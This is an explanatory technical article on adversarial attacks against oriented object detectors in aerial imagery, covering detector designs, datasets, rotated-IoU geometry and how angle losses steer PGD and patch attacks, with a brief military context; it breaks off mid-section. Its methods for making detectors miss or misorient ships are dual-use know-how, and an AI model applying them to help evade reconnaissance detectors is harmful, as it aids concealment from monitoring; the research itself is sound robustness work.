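# Adversarial attacks on oriented object detectors in aerial imagery, and training to resist them

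## How oriented detectors work and what it means to attack one

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of objects, each with a class, a confidence score and a box marking its location. Most detectors return upright boxes, whose sides are parallel to the image's edges. An oriented detector returns rotated boxes, so it has to predict an angle as well as a position, a size and a class. Researchers developed oriented detectors largely for aerial imagery, which is taken from satellites or aircraft looking roughly straight down. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the image, or the scene in front of the camera, to make the detector's output wrong. An attack on an oriented detector can target the predicted angle as well as the other outputs.

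Detectors need the angle because a ship seen from overhead can point anywhere, whereas gravity keeps people and cars the right way up in a street photograph. *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2021) found that the objects in its collection of overhead images were about equally likely to point in any direction.

Upright boxes can cause a detector to miss ships moored side by side. Suppose each ship is 120 pixels long and 20 wide, with 4 pixels of water between neighbours, and the row sits at 45° to the image's edges. The upright box around each ship is then a square 99 pixels on a side, and the ship fills only a quarter of it. The boxes of two neighbouring ships share 52% of the area they cover together. Most detectors end with non-maximum suppression, which goes through the boxes from the highest score down and deletes any that overlap a kept box of the same class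 by more than a threshold. The usual threshold for upright boxes on aerial images is 0.3, so even if the detector had drawn a perfect upright box around every ship, this step would delete the boxes of the neighbours on either side of each ship it kept. Rotated boxes around the same ships do not overlap at all.

*DOTA* (Xia, Bai and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect on real images. A Faster R-CNN detector trained on upright boxes reached an average precision (a score from 0 to 100, defined below) of 50.04 for ships when judged against upright boxes, but 9.51 when judged against rotated boxes. A version trained to output rotated boxes scored 37.16 on the same rotated-box test. Part of that gap comes from the test itself, since an upright box can hardly match a thin tilted one. For storage tanks, which are round, training on rotated boxes raised the score only from 57.52 to 59.28.

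### The oriented box

An oriented box is a rotated rectangle (x, y, w, h, θ), where (x, y) is the centre, w the long side, h the short side and θ the angle between the long side and the image's horizontal axis. The aspect ratio r is w divided by h, so the ships above have r = 6. *Align Deep Features for Oriented Object Detection* (Han, Ding and colleagues, 2020) defines θ from −45° to 135°. Other detectors start the range elsewhere, but 180° is enough to describe every rectangle because rotating a rectangle by 180° about its centre leaves it unchanged.

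A ship heading north-east and a ship heading south-west therefore get the same box, and the five numbers don't show which end is the bow. Some of the raw labels do include this information. Xia and colleagues had annotators mark four corners per object and, for ships, planes and vehicles among others, put the first corner at the object's "head". A detector that predicts θ over 180° discards this information. An attack on this output can therefore cause an error of at most 90° in θ and cannot reverse a ship's apparent heading.

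Box angles of −44° and 134° are far apart as numbers but only 2° apart as orientations, which gives some angle losses a jump known as the boundary discontinuity.

### From image to boxes in two detectors

*Oriented R-CNN for Object Detection* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues) describes a typical two-stage detector, which proposes regions that may hold an object, then classifies and refines them. A standard image network (ResNet-50 with a feature pyramid) turns a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image into five grids of features, from fine to coarse. At every grid point, the proposal stage starts from three upright template boxes, called anchors, and predicts an objectness score and six offsets for each. The grid spacings range from 4 to 64 pixels, which gives about 262,000 candidates.

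None of the six offsets is an angle. Four of them fix the upright rectangle that encloses the tilted object. The other two, Δα and Δβ, give how far the object's top corner lies from the midpoint of the rectangle's top side, and how far its right corner lies from the midpoint of the right side. The other two corners follow by symmetry. The result is generally a parallelogram, which the detector makes into a rectangle by stretching the shorter diagonal to the length of the longer one. Only then does the proposal have an angle θ. To rotate a proposal, an attacker has to change Δα and Δβ.

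After an initial clean-up, the detector passes the 1,000 highest-scoring proposals to the classification stage. An object with no proposals among them never reaches the classifier and is lost. For each remaining proposal, the detector places a 7 × 7 sampling grid along the proposal's angle and samples the features inside. From these it computes a probability for each of the K object classes and for "background", and a second set of offsets that refine the box. It drops boxes whose class probability is 0.05 or less and runs non-maximum suppression again, now on rotated boxes with a threshold of 0.1. Because the sampling grid follows the proposal's angle, a badly rotated proposal for a ship would include water and parts of neighbouring hulls in the classifier's input, so an error in the angle can cause an error in the class.

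S2A-Net, the detector of Han and colleagues, is a one-stage design with no separate list of proposals. It places one square anchor at each point of its feature grids, 21,824 of them for the same image. A small network predicts five numbers per anchor, θ among them, and so turns each square into a rotated anchor. The next layer moves the nine sampling points of its 3 × 3 filter so that they fall inside that rotated anchor. A final module then outputs a score for every class and five offsets that correct the rotated anchor. One of these is the angle target,

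```
Δθ = (θ_true − θ_anchor + kπ) / π
```

where the integer k keeps the difference inside the 180° range. Han and colleagues also tested how much the angle-guided sampling contributes. Replacing it with ordinary convolution lowered mean average precision on the DOTA dataset from 74.12 to 71.11, and lowered the score for ships from 87.25 to 82.27. Much of the detector's accuracy survives without the aligned features, then, though ships lose more than the average class.

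| Output an attacker can aim at | Oriented R-CNN | S2A-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | Objectness and six offsets per anchor; 1,000 go forward | No proposal list; the rotated anchors play a similar part |
| Class scores | K + 1 probabilities per proposal | One score per class and anchor |
| Box offsets | Predicted in both stages | Predicted in both modules |
| Angle | Implicit in two corner shifts, then refined | Predicted directly in both modules |

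During training, a loss function measures how wrong these outputs are. In its general form it is a weighted sum:

```
L = L_cls + λ_box · L_box + λ_θ · L_θ
```

L_cls penalises wrong classes, L_box wrong positions and sizes, and L_θ wrong angles; the λ are weights. *Anchor-free Oriented Proposal Generator for Object Detection* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) writes the three terms separately for its proposal network. S2A-Net includes the angle in the box term as one of five coordinates, and the proposal stage of Oriented R-CNN has no angle term. An attacker who wants to target only the angle has to isolate that coordinate or write a new loss.

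### Datasets and scores

Four public datasets with oriented labels recur in this field.

The first version of DOTA, from 2017, has 2,806 images up to about 4,000 pixels on a side. It has 188,282 labelled objects in 15 classes, including ships, planes, helicopters, vehicles, bridges, harbours and tennis courts. Ding and colleagues' version 2.0 has 11,268 images and 1,793,658 objects in 18 classes. Researchers usually cut the large images into overlapping 1,024-pixel tiles.

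Cheng and colleagues made DIOR-R by adding oriented labels to DIOR, an older dataset with upright labels. It has 23,463 images of 800 × 800 pixels and 192,512 objects, though later papers give slightly different totals. Its 20 classes include ships, aircraft, vehicles, dams and windmills.

*A High Resolution Optical Satellite Image Dataset for Ship Recognition* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2017) presents HRSC2016, which contains only ships: 2,976 of them, in 26 categories, across 1,061 harbour images from Google Earth. Most of the ships are long and thin, so the dataset is well suited to studying the damage from a wrong angle.

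The UCAS-AOD dataset has 14,596 objects in two classes, with 1,000 images of aircraft and 510 of cars (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Oriented RepPoints for Aerial Object Detection*). It is an easy dataset. An upright detector that Xia and colleagues trained on it scored 89.41 on UCAS-AOD's test images and 53.55 on DOTA's.

To score a detection, evaluators compare its box B with the true box G by their rotated IoU (intersection over union), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

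```
IoU(B, G) = area(B ∩ G) / ( area(B) + area(G) − area(B ∩ G) )
```

They then rank all detections of one class by confidence and go down the list from the highest. A detection is correct if its IoU with a true box of that class that no earlier detection has matched reaches a set threshold, and a false alarm otherwise. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. The area under the precision-recall curve is the class's average precision, and the mean over classes is mAP. The score is called mAP50 when the threshold is 0.5 and mAP75 when it is 0.75.

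Oriented R-CNN reaches 75.87 on DOTA by mAP50, the usual measure. *RiO-DETR* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.8 for the largest version of a newer transformer-based detector. Scores can be much lower at a stricter overlap threshold. On five DOTA classes, S2A-Net scored 75.8 at a threshold of 0.5 and 46.3 at 0.75. Han and colleagues computed both figures after converting its output to upright boxes.

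Clean scores also depend on the dataset and the exact scoring rule, which matters when comparing how much attacks lower scores in different papers. An oriented Faster R-CNN with the same backbone scores 69.05 on DOTA in the comparison by Xie and colleagues and 59.54 on DIOR-R in *Category-Aware Dynamic Label Assignment with High-Quality Oriented Proposal* (2024). On HRSC2016, S2A-Net scores 90.17 under one common version of average precision and 95.01 under another.

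### The vocabulary of attack

Training changes the network's weights to reduce the loss on fixed images. The basic attack instead changes the image to increase the loss, with the weights held fixed.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on their own model and uses it against another model whose internals they do not know. Building their own model is fairly easy here because the datasets are public, as is the official code for Oriented R-CNN and S2A-Net.

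A pixel perturbation is a small change to many pixels of the image file. Its budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, so with ε = 8 no value moves by more than about 3% of the range. The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

```
x_{t+1} = Clip_{x, ε} ( x_t + α · sign( ∇_x L(x_t, y) ) )
```

Here x is the clean image, x_t the altered image after t steps, y the correct labels and α the step size. Each step computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, then moves each value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The Clip operation then keeps every value within ε of the clean image and within the range 0 to 255. After ten or twenty steps, the image looks the same to a person but the loss is usually far higher. To steer the detector towards a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces y with that answer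 and moves the pixel values in the direction that lowers the loss.

The choice of L determines which of the detector's outputs the attack targets. The whole training loss targets all of them at once, while L_cls alone targets the class scores. An angle-targeted attack uses a loss that makes the predicted angle wrong, for instance L_θ by itself, or the distance to an angle 90° off. Several anchors usually cover the same ship, so if the attack spoils only the best box, the detector may keep the next best one instead. The attack therefore has to spoil most of them.

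An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, printed or pasted onto the scene and optimised to mislead a detector. Its pixels can be any printable colour, but its size and placement are limited. It has to work from any heading and in changing light, so attackers optimise it over many random rotations, scales and brightness levels. The number of pixels it covers depends on the image's resolution. Ding and colleagues give 0.1 metres per pixel for the airborne images in DOTA and 0.81 for those from the Gaofen-2 satellite. A patch two metres square would cover 400 pixels in the airborne images and about six in the satellite ones.

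Military users care about these detectors because they can count ships in a port or aircraft on an apron over far more imagery than analysts could review by hand. *Aerial Image Object Detection With Vision Transformer Detector (ViTDet)* (Wang and Tien, 2023), written at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government, lists "intelligence monitoring" among the uses of aerial detection. An oriented box also gives a ship's length and the line along which it lies. Military users also have reason to want other people's detectors to fail. A ship's owner can paint its deck but normally has no access to the other side's image files, so a patch is the more natural attack for the owner. Pixel perturbation is more natural for someone with access to the images between camera and detector.

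Adversarial training exposes a detector to attacked images during training so that it learns to resist them. Clean accuracy is the detector's score on unmodified images, and robust accuracy is its score on attacked ones. A weak attack can overstate robust accuracy, so a demanding test uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

A successful attack on an object has one of three results. The detector may miss the object because the attack has lowered its score below the cut-off. It may report the object under the wrong class, which counts as a miss in the true class and a false alarm in the other, lowering average precision in both. Or it may report the right class with a wrong box, one that is shifted, resized or rotated. A wrong box counts as an error only if its IoU with the true box falls below the threshold, so an attack can rotate a ship's box by some angle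 without changing mAP50.

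## What geometry says about the damage a wrong angle can do

Suppose an attack changes only the angle of a detection, leaving its centre, side lengths, class and score correct. The rotated IoU then depends only on the angle Δ between the predicted and true boxes, from 0° to 90°, and the aspect ratio r. *ARS-DETR* (Zeng, Chen et al., 2023) gives the formula in closed form, and the derivation below reaches the same result in a way that is easier to check by hand.

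### The overlap of two crossed boxes

With the short side as the unit of length, each box has sides r and 1 and area r. If the boxes share an area A, their IoU is A / (2r − A), so we only need to find A.

At large angles the boxes cross like an X. The ends of each box stick out past the other, so only the long sides bound the overlap. Two strips of width 1 that cross at an angle Δ share a rhombus of area 1/sin Δ, which gives

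```
IoU = 1 / (2r sin Δ − 1)        when tan(Δ/2) ≥ 1/r
```

The condition ensures that the rhombus fits inside both boxes. Measured from the centre along either box's long axis, the farthest corners of the rhombus lie at 1/(2 tan(Δ/2)) and the box ends at r/2. For r = 5, the formula holds for angles of 22.6° or more.

At smaller angles the box ends cut off the tips of the rhombus and leave an octagon. (Two rectangles can never share a polygon with more than eight sides, as *Learning a Rotation Invariant Detector with Rotatable Bounding Box* (2017) points out.) The easiest way to find its area is to start from the whole true box and subtract the four corners that the rotated box fails to cover. Each corner is a right-angled triangle, and opposite corners are equal. Writing t for tan(Δ/2), one pair has legs (r − t)/2 and tan Δ · (r − t)/2. The other pair has legs (1 − rt)/2 and tan Δ · (1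 − rt)/2. The four areas add up to S:

```
S   = (tan Δ / 4) · [ (r − t)² + (1 − rt)² ]
IoU = (r − S) / (r + S)         when tan(Δ/2) < 1/r
```

The smaller pair of triangles vanishes when rt = 1, and the rhombus formula applies from that angle upward. For r = 5 this angle is 22.6°, where both formulas give 0.35.

If a detector predicts the box of a ship 100 pixels long and 20 wide correctly except for a 16° error in angle, the predicted box misses four triangles at the corners of the true box. The two large ones are 49 pixels long and 14 wide and cover 339 pixels each, while the two small ones cover about one pixel each. The boxes share 1,320 of the 2,680 pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.49.

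### The angle that breaks a match

For a square, the IoU falls to 0.71 at an angle error of 45° and returns to 1 at 90°. An angle error alone therefore cannot make a detection of a square object fail to match at an IoU threshold of 0.5. At 0.75, it can do so only if the error is between 25.5° and 64.5°.

At r = 1.5, the IoU keeps falling as the angle error grows and reaches exactly 0.5 at 90°. Zeng and colleagues identify this ratio as the dividing line above which a wrong angle alone can push the IoU below the 0.5 threshold. *Metric-aligned Sample Selection and Critical Feature Sampling for Oriented Object Detection* (2023) reports that 1.5 is also the most common aspect ratio in remote sensing. If so, many aerial objects are at or near this dividing line.

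At r = 5, a reasonable figure for a ship, an angle error of 15.7° breaks the match at the 0.5 threshold, and an error of 6.5° breaks it at 0.75. Both angles fall in the octagon range. The shorter rhombus formula would overestimate the breaking angle at 0.5 as 17.5°. It gives the right angle at that threshold only for aspect ratios between 1.5 and about 1.73.

| r | Lowest IoU from angle error alone | Error that breaks a match at 0.5 | Error that breaks a match at 0.75 | DOTA objects of roughly this shape |
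|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | none | 25.5° (up to 64.5°) | Storage tanks, roundabouts, airliners |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | none | 20.8° | Soccer fields, many fighter jets |
| 3 | 0.20 | 27.6° | 10.8° | Small vehicles, small boats |
| 5 | 0.11 | 15.7° | 6.5° | Ships, buses and lorries |
| 8 | 0.07 | 9.6° | 4.1° | Destroyers, long bridges, piers |

The last column uses typical dimensions of the objects, not measurements of DOTA's boxes. For example, an Airbus A320 is about 38 metres long and 36 metres across the wings, and a full-size soccer pitch is 105 metres by 68. *On the Arbitrary-Oriented Object Detection* (Yang, Yan and He, 2020) treats bridges, small vehicles, large vehicles, ships and harbours as elongated, though shapes vary a good deal within each class.

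For r of 3 or more, the breaking angle is roughly 80° divided by r at the 0.5 threshold and 33° divided by r at 0.75, so a small angle error can break the match on a long object. For a box with r = 9, Yang and colleagues give an IoU loss of 0.02 for an error of 0.25° and 0.05 for 0.5°. The formula above gives 0.02 and 0.04.

### What each threshold hides

Rotating the predicted box of every airliner in DOTA by 45°, with no other change, would barely affect the plane class's average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but the same rotation applied to ships would eliminate nearly every match. How much an angle-targeted attack lowers mAP50 therefore depends heavily on how many of the test classes are long and thin, and an unchanged mAP50 is weak evidence that the predicted angles are still accurate.

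Ordinary angle errors on unattacked images already show the effect. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Orientation Learning for Weakly Supervised Oriented Object Detection*, propose a score called orientation-aware AP. It multiplies each IoU by a weight that shrinks with the angle error,

```
W = 1 − √(Δ / 90°)
```

and counts a match only if the product exceeds 0.5. Their detector predicts oriented boxes but learns its angles without any angle labels. On DOTA's validation images, its score for planes fell from 89.4 under the usual rule to 64.9 under the new one, and its score for helicopters fell from 56.0 to 11.9. Ships lost much less, from 88.2 to 79.1, and large vehicles went only from 77.9 to 76.4.

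Aspect ratio doesn't explain the whole pattern, since harbours are elongated and still fell from 71.5 to 50.7. Part of the reason may be that the weight drops steeply as the angle error rises from zero. An error of 1° cuts the IoU by about a tenth, so a box with an IoU of 0.55 and a nearly perfect angle fails the test. The score is useful for detecting angle errors but is a poor measure of their size.

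Raising the threshold to 0.75 is the more common remedy. Zeng and colleagues argue for it because at 0.75 objects of every shape have a limited tolerance for angle error. They compared seven oriented detectors on DOTA. Scores ranged from 72.45 to 75.29 at 0.5 and from 39.84 to 46.56 at 0.75. S2A-Net ranked first at 0.5 but second to last at 0.75. *Rethinking Boundary Discontinuity Problem for Oriented Object Detection* (2023) adopts the 0.75 threshold as its main measure, and *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025), a benchmark of drone images, reports it beside the 0.5 score. Both cite the 0.75 score's sensitivity to angle as the reason.

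The 0.75 threshold is also sensitive to errors other than angle. Shifting a box sideways by one seventh of its width lowers the IoU to 0.75, and for the 20-pixel-wide ship that is less than 3 pixels. A drop in mAP75 under attack could come entirely from shifted centres, so it doesn't prove that the attack changed the predicted angle.

A box turned by 180° still has an IoU of 1 with the true box, so a reversed heading passes both thresholds. This matters for detectors that predict heading through a separate output, such as the one by Yang and colleagues, which uses a classifier to choose which of the box's four sides holds the object's head. An attack could make every ship in a harbour appear to point the other way without changing mAP50 or mAP75. To catch this, an evaluation needs an explicit angle condition. *TRR360D* (2023), a dataset of rotated tables in document images, has one. Its boxes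 carry a full 360° angle, and a detection counts only if its IoU exceeds 0.5 and its angle is less than 90° off.

### Measuring the angle directly

The simplest alternative is to match detections to objects as usual and then report the angle errors in degrees. *2.5D Object Detection for Intelligent Roadside Infrastructure* (2025) does this for vehicles seen by roadside cameras, because large orientation errors can still leave a high IoU. Jang and colleagues do the same for aerial images. Oriented R-CNN's average error on its matched boxes in DOTA was 3.0°, and 91% of those boxes were within 5°. These figures are for clean images, so they provide a baseline for measuring an attack. Long objects leave little room for further error. If a ship with r = 5 already has a box 3° off, another 3.5° in the same direction is enough to lose the match at an IoU threshold of 0.75.

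A single average over all classes can mislead, though. By Ding and colleagues' class counts, small vehicles, large vehicles and ships make up 71% of the labelled objects in the first version of DOTA, and planes make up 7%, so an attack that scrambled only the angles of planes would barely change the average.

The matching step also biases the average angle error, because it keeps only boxes that pass the IoU test. For a ship with r = 5, a box that is 30° off fails the test, and the average error on matched boxes can't exceed about 16°, however strong the attack. A stronger attack may even lower the average by pushing the worst boxes out of the sample. For a square object, the average can include errors of any size, so a figure that pools the two is hard to interpret.

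Studies should therefore report angle error by aspect ratio, together with the share of objects still matched in each group. *Slender Object Detection* (2020) already groups objects this way, with cuts at ratios of 3 and 5. A further cut at 1.5 makes sense for angle attacks, because below that ratio no rotation can break a match at an overlap threshold of 0.5. Matching by centre distance instead of overlap would remove the bias, but the scores would no longer be comparable with published ones.

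When an object is nearly square, a change of a pixel or two in either side can swap which one is longer and turn θ by 90°, because the convention used here measures θ from the long side. The recorded error is then the largest possible, although the box has hardly changed. *Adaptive Period Embedding for Representing Oriented Objects in Aerial Images* (Zhu, Wu and Du, 2019) points out that the angle of a square repeats every 90° instead of every 180°. The swap is harmless where only the box matters, but it can matter for a plane, whose long side may follow the fuselage or the wings depending on the type. Reporting how many errors are close to 90° would let readers separate these swaps from real rotation.

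### When more than the angle moves

The analysis so far assumes that the attack changes only the box's angle. A real perturbation will usually change its centre, side lengths and score too, because these outputs share most of the network. The breaking angles in the table are therefore upper limits, unless the other errors happen to offset the rotation.

Small errors that would each leave a match intact can break it when combined. If the box for the 100 × 20 pixel ship is 5° off, the IoU is 0.80. If the box is instead shifted sideways by 2.5 pixels, the IoU is 0.78. With both errors, the IoU is 0.745, which is below the 0.75 threshold for a match.

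A wrong angle can also make the detector delete neighbouring boxes. In the row of moored ships described earlier, rotating one box by about 22° raises its IoU with each neighbouring box above the 0.1 threshold of non-maximum suppression. If the rotated box has the highest score of the three, the detector deletes both neighbours, leaving all three ships without a correct box. If it has the lowest, the detector deletes only the rotated box.

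The geometry does not account for scores, so compact objects are immune only to attacks that leave the score above the cut-off. Only tests on real detectors can show how often attacks do that. How easily an attacker can turn the predicted angle depends on the loss function used to train the detector.

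## How the choice of angle loss shapes an attack

A white-box attack finds errors that its chosen loss counts as large, which are not always the errors that ruin a box. Oriented detectors learn orientation in four main ways. Some regress the angle directly, some classify it into bins, some compare boxes as Gaussian distributions, and some predict a point on a circle that represents the angle. Designers developed these methods for training, and a loss that trains a detector well can still lead an attack to errors that don't ruin the box.

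The numbers below are calculated from the published formulas, not measured on attacked detectors. The calculations are for boxes with the correct centre and side lengths. As before, Δ is the real angle error, from 0° to 90°.

### Direct regression and the jump at the boundary

The oldest approach treats the angle like any other number. The network predicts θ, and a smooth L1 loss penalises the difference d from the true value, in radians:

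```
L_θ = d² / 2        when |d| < 1
L_θ = |d| − 1/2     otherwise
```

If a detector's angles run from −90° to 90° and a ship with r = 5 lies at 89°, a prediction of −89° is only 2° off and has a rotated IoU of 0.91. But the two numbers differ by 178°, so the loss is 2.61. A 2° error away from the boundary gives a loss of 0.0006, about 4,000 times smaller.

This boundary discontinuity can make an attack fail. Suppose the ship's true angle is 89° and the detector's clean prediction is 88°. To raise the loss, the attack pushes the prediction down through 60° and 30°. At −1° the box lies straight across the ship, so the angular error is at its largest, and the loss is 1.07. But the loss keeps rising as the box turns back into line with the ship, and reaches 2.62 at −90°, where the box is only 1° off. An attack strong enough to get that far leaves the box almost correct. If the clean prediction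 is −89°, the loss is near its maximum before the attack starts, and the gradient pushes the angle towards the end of the range at −90°. The box hardly moves, and the detector looks robust.

For a detector that confines its output to this range, the loss peaks at whichever end of the range is farther from the true angle, where the real error is 90° minus the absolute value of the true angle. If ships with r = 5 point in all directions equally, an attack that fully maximised the loss would leave 17% of them within 15.7° of their true orientation, close enough to still match at an IoU threshold of 0.5. For r = 3, the share that still matches is 31%. Accuracy could even rise with the attack budget, because a stronger attack more often turns boxes past 90° from their true orientation. If the detector doesn't confine its output, the attack can keep turning the box, and the real error rises and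 falls as it turns.

How often this happens depends on what the angle is measured from. The first module of S2A-Net starts from unrotated anchors, so the loss can jump for objects whose angles are near the end of the range. The second module corrects an anchor that already has roughly the right angle, so an attack there overshoots only if it turns the box more than 90°. S2A-Net also divides the angle difference by π, which reduces the loss from 2.61 to 0.49 but doesn't remove the jump.

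Some detectors limit the angle to a 90° range and let either side count as the width. *Rethinking Rotated Object Detection with Gaussian Wasserstein Distance Loss* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true box has sides (10, 70) at −25° and the prediction has sides (70, 10) at −115°, which is the same rectangle. With the usual logarithmic size offsets, smooth L1 gives a loss of 1.07 for the angle and 1.45 for each side, a total of 3.96 for a perfect prediction. Oriented R-CNN's proposal stage predicts corner shifts instead of an angle, but these can jump too. When a nearly upright box tips from one side to the other, its top corner moves from one end of the enclosing rectangle's top side to the other.

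Smooth L1 has another weakness as an attack loss. Yang and colleagues point out that, for a given angle error, it stays constant as the aspect ratio changes, while the IoU changes sharply. An error of 45° gives a loss of 0.31 for both a storage tank, which keeps an IoU of 0.71, and a ship with r = 5, whose IoU falls to 0.16. This hardly matters in an image with one object, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. In a harbour with hundreds of objects, the attack adds up their gradients, and where two objects push the same pixel in opposite directions, the larger gradient determines the sign. Smooth L1 does not give more weight in this sum to ships, even though the same angle error lowers their IoU more.

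A periodic loss removes the jump. Zhao and Li (2023), in *ABFL*, base theirs on the von Mises distribution, a bell curve wrapped around a circle:

```
L_θ = 1 − exp( κ · cos 2d ) / ( 2π · I₀(κ) · γ )
```

Here I₀ is a Bessel function that normalises the curve, κ sets how narrow the curve is, and γ scales the loss so that it is close to 0 for a correct angle. The loss has the same value at an error of 180° and reaches 1 at 90°, so an attack that increases the loss turns the box towards the worst angle. Zhao and Li tried values of κ from 2 to 50. At κ = 10, the gradient is strongest at an error of about 9° and roughly 4,000 times weaker at 45°. In a crowded image, the attack would then neglect a ship whose box it had already turned halfway. At κ = 2, the gradient at 45° is still a third of its peak.

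### Bins and the steps they create

Angle classification avoids the jump by asking which of, say, 180 one-degree bins the angle falls in. Yang and colleagues, in their 2020 work on arbitrary-oriented detection, write the label and the decoding essentially as follows, for bins of width ω:

```
k      = floor( θ_true / ω )
θ_pred = ω · ( 0.5 + index of the highest-scoring bin )
```

Rounding an angle to the nearest bin introduces an error of at most ω/2, where ω is the bin width. Circular Smooth Label (CSL) spreads the label over neighbouring bins with a window that wraps around the ends of the range, so a bin just above −90° can get partial credit when the true angle is 89°.

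Picking the highest-scoring angle bin is not differentiable. As the scores shift, the predicted angle stays the same until another bin scores highest, and then it jumps. An attacker therefore can't follow the gradient of the angle and has to target the bin scores instead.

Raising the ordinary classification loss is a poor way to cause a large angle error. Every bin outside the window has a label of zero, so the loss doesn't distinguish a bin 10° away from one 90° away. Raising the loss also gives the strongest push to wrong bins that already score well, and these will often be close to the right one. With a window six bins wide on each side, the attack might produce an error of only 7°. For a ship with r = 5, that breaks the match at an IoU threshold of 0.75 but not at 0.5.

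An attacker who knows this would raise the score of the bin 90° away until it passed the current leader's. The box would stay the same at small budgets, then turn by 90° at once. Accuracy plotted against the budget would stay flat and then drop, so someone who tested only up to ε = 2 could mistake a narrow lead for real robustness. The gap between the top score and the highest score among harmful bins would show how close the drop is.

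Yang and colleagues also propose a shorter code that writes the bin number in a few bits, using a Gray code, in which neighbouring bins differ by one bit. Small angle changes flip few bits, but flipping one bit can change the angle a lot. In their three-bit example, the bins run 000, 001, 011, 010 and so on. Flipping the middle bit of 000 gives 010, which is three bins away, or 67.5° when eight bins cover 180°. With eight bits, an attacker could turn the box by 89° by pushing just one output across its threshold.

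### Gaussian losses and the blind spot for squares

Gaussian losses replace each box with a two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution. Its centre is the box's centre, and its spread along each axis follows the box's sides. The square root of the spread matrix Σ, as Yang and colleagues give it for the Gaussian Wasserstein distance (GWD), is

```
Σ^(1/2) = | (w/2)cos²θ + (h/2)sin²θ     ((w−h)/2)·cosθ·sinθ   |
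          | ((w−h)/2)·cosθ·sinθ         (w/2)sin²θ + (h/2)cos²θ |
```

Turning the box by 180° leaves the matrix unchanged, as does turning it by 90° and swapping its sides, so the loss has no jump at the boundary. If w = h, the off-diagonal terms vanish and both diagonal terms equal w/2 for every θ, so any loss computed from this matrix has an angle gradient of exactly zero. Llerena, Zeni and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gaussian Bounding Boxes and Probabilistic Intersection-over-Union for Object Detection* that the orientation of a square box therefore cannot be decoded from its Gaussian.

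GWD measures the cost of moving one distribution onto the other. Three further losses compare the Gaussians differently. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KLD) measures how poorly one distribution stands in for the other. KFIoU multiplies the two Gaussians, a step borrowed from the Kalman filter, and treats the product as the overlap. ProbIoU starts from the area under the geometric mean of the two densities. When only the angle is wrong, these three reduce to functions of the same quantity g:

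```
g       = (r − 1/r)² · sin²Δ
q       = √(1 + g/4)

KLD     = g / 2
KFIoU   = 1 / (4q − 1)
ProbIoU = 1 − √(1 − 1/q)
```

KFIoU can't exceed 1/3, so the table below shows it multiplied by three for comparison with a real IoU. A bad box has a high smooth L1 value and low values in the other columns.

| Box and angle error | Rotated IoU | Smooth L1 | 3 × KFIoU | ProbIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1, 45° off | 0.71 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
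| r = 1.5, 90° off | 0.50 | 1.07 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| r = 5, 2° off, across the boundary | 0.91 | 2.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| r = 5, 16° off | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| r = 5, 90° off | 0.11 | 1.07 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The Gaussian measures rank the three ship boxes correctly, whereas smooth L1 is highest for the box that is almost right. But KFIoU barely changes with the 16° error that makes a box fail to match. *MKIoU Loss* (2022) reports the same weakness in training. Near the true box, KFIoU is much larger than the actual IoU, which makes the loss insensitive where precision matters.

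These losses give long objects a sensible weighting in an attack without extra work from the attacker. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning High-Precision Bounding Box for Rotated Object Detection via Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show that the angle gradient of KLD is proportional to (r − 1/r)² · sin 2Δ, where r is the aspect ratio and Δ is the angle error. They also write that the gradient is at least sin 2Δ, with equality for a square, but their formula gives zero for a square. The factor (r − 1/r)² is 0.7 at r = 1.5, 7 at r = 3, 23 at r = 5 and 62 at r = 8, so a few long piers could dominate an attack on an image of a busy port.

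GWD also depends on object size. At the same angle error, its squared distance is 16 times larger for a 100 × 20 pixel ship than for a 25 × 5 pixel vehicle. Yang and colleagues pass the distance through a function that levels off, which limits large values but leaves the loss nearly flat at large errors. With the square root as that function and their constant τ set to 1, the ship's loss reaches 0.89 at an error of 10° and only 0.98 at 90°. An attack that maximizes this loss therefore gains most of the increase before the angle error is large enough to break the match at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

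These losses matter to an attacker because designers use them to raise clean accuracy. In *The KFIoU Loss for Rotated Object Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained the same RetinaNet detector on DOTA with each loss. It scored 64.17 with smooth L1, 68.93 with GWD, 71.28 with KLD and 70.64 with KFIoU.

The blind spot doesn't mean that the angle of a square object is safe. It means that an attack on the training loss won't look there. *MKIoU Loss* adds a separate angle loss for squares, and so do Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, a recent version of the widely used YOLO family of fast detectors. Their addition is

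```
L_angle ∝ exp( −log²(w/h) / λ² ) · sin²(2Δ)
```

An attacker who uses this loss term as YOLO26's angle loss will aim at the wrong targets, because the exponential gives squares a weight of 1 and long boxes much less. With λ = 1, a ship with r = 5 would get a weight of 0.075. The sine factor peaks at an angle error of 45° and returns to zero at 90°, so maximizing it does not push the predicted box perpendicular to the ship. The loss term makes sense for training because the rotated IoU loss already constrains long boxes.

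YOLO26 also drops the sigmoid that earlier versions applied to the angle output. The sigmoid flattens at both ends of the angle range. At 134°, one degree from the end, the angle responds about 45 times less to the network's raw output than it does in the middle. Objects near the boundary would contribute almost nothing to an attack on a detector that uses the sigmoid.

### Codes on a circle

A detector can avoid the boundary altogether by predicting a point on a circle. *Rethinking Boundary Discontinuity Problem for Oriented Object Detection* uses the code (cos 2θ, sin 2θ) and recovers the angle with an arctangent:

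```
z      = (u, v),   trained towards (cos 2θ, sin 2θ)
θ_pred = ½ · atan2(v, u)
```

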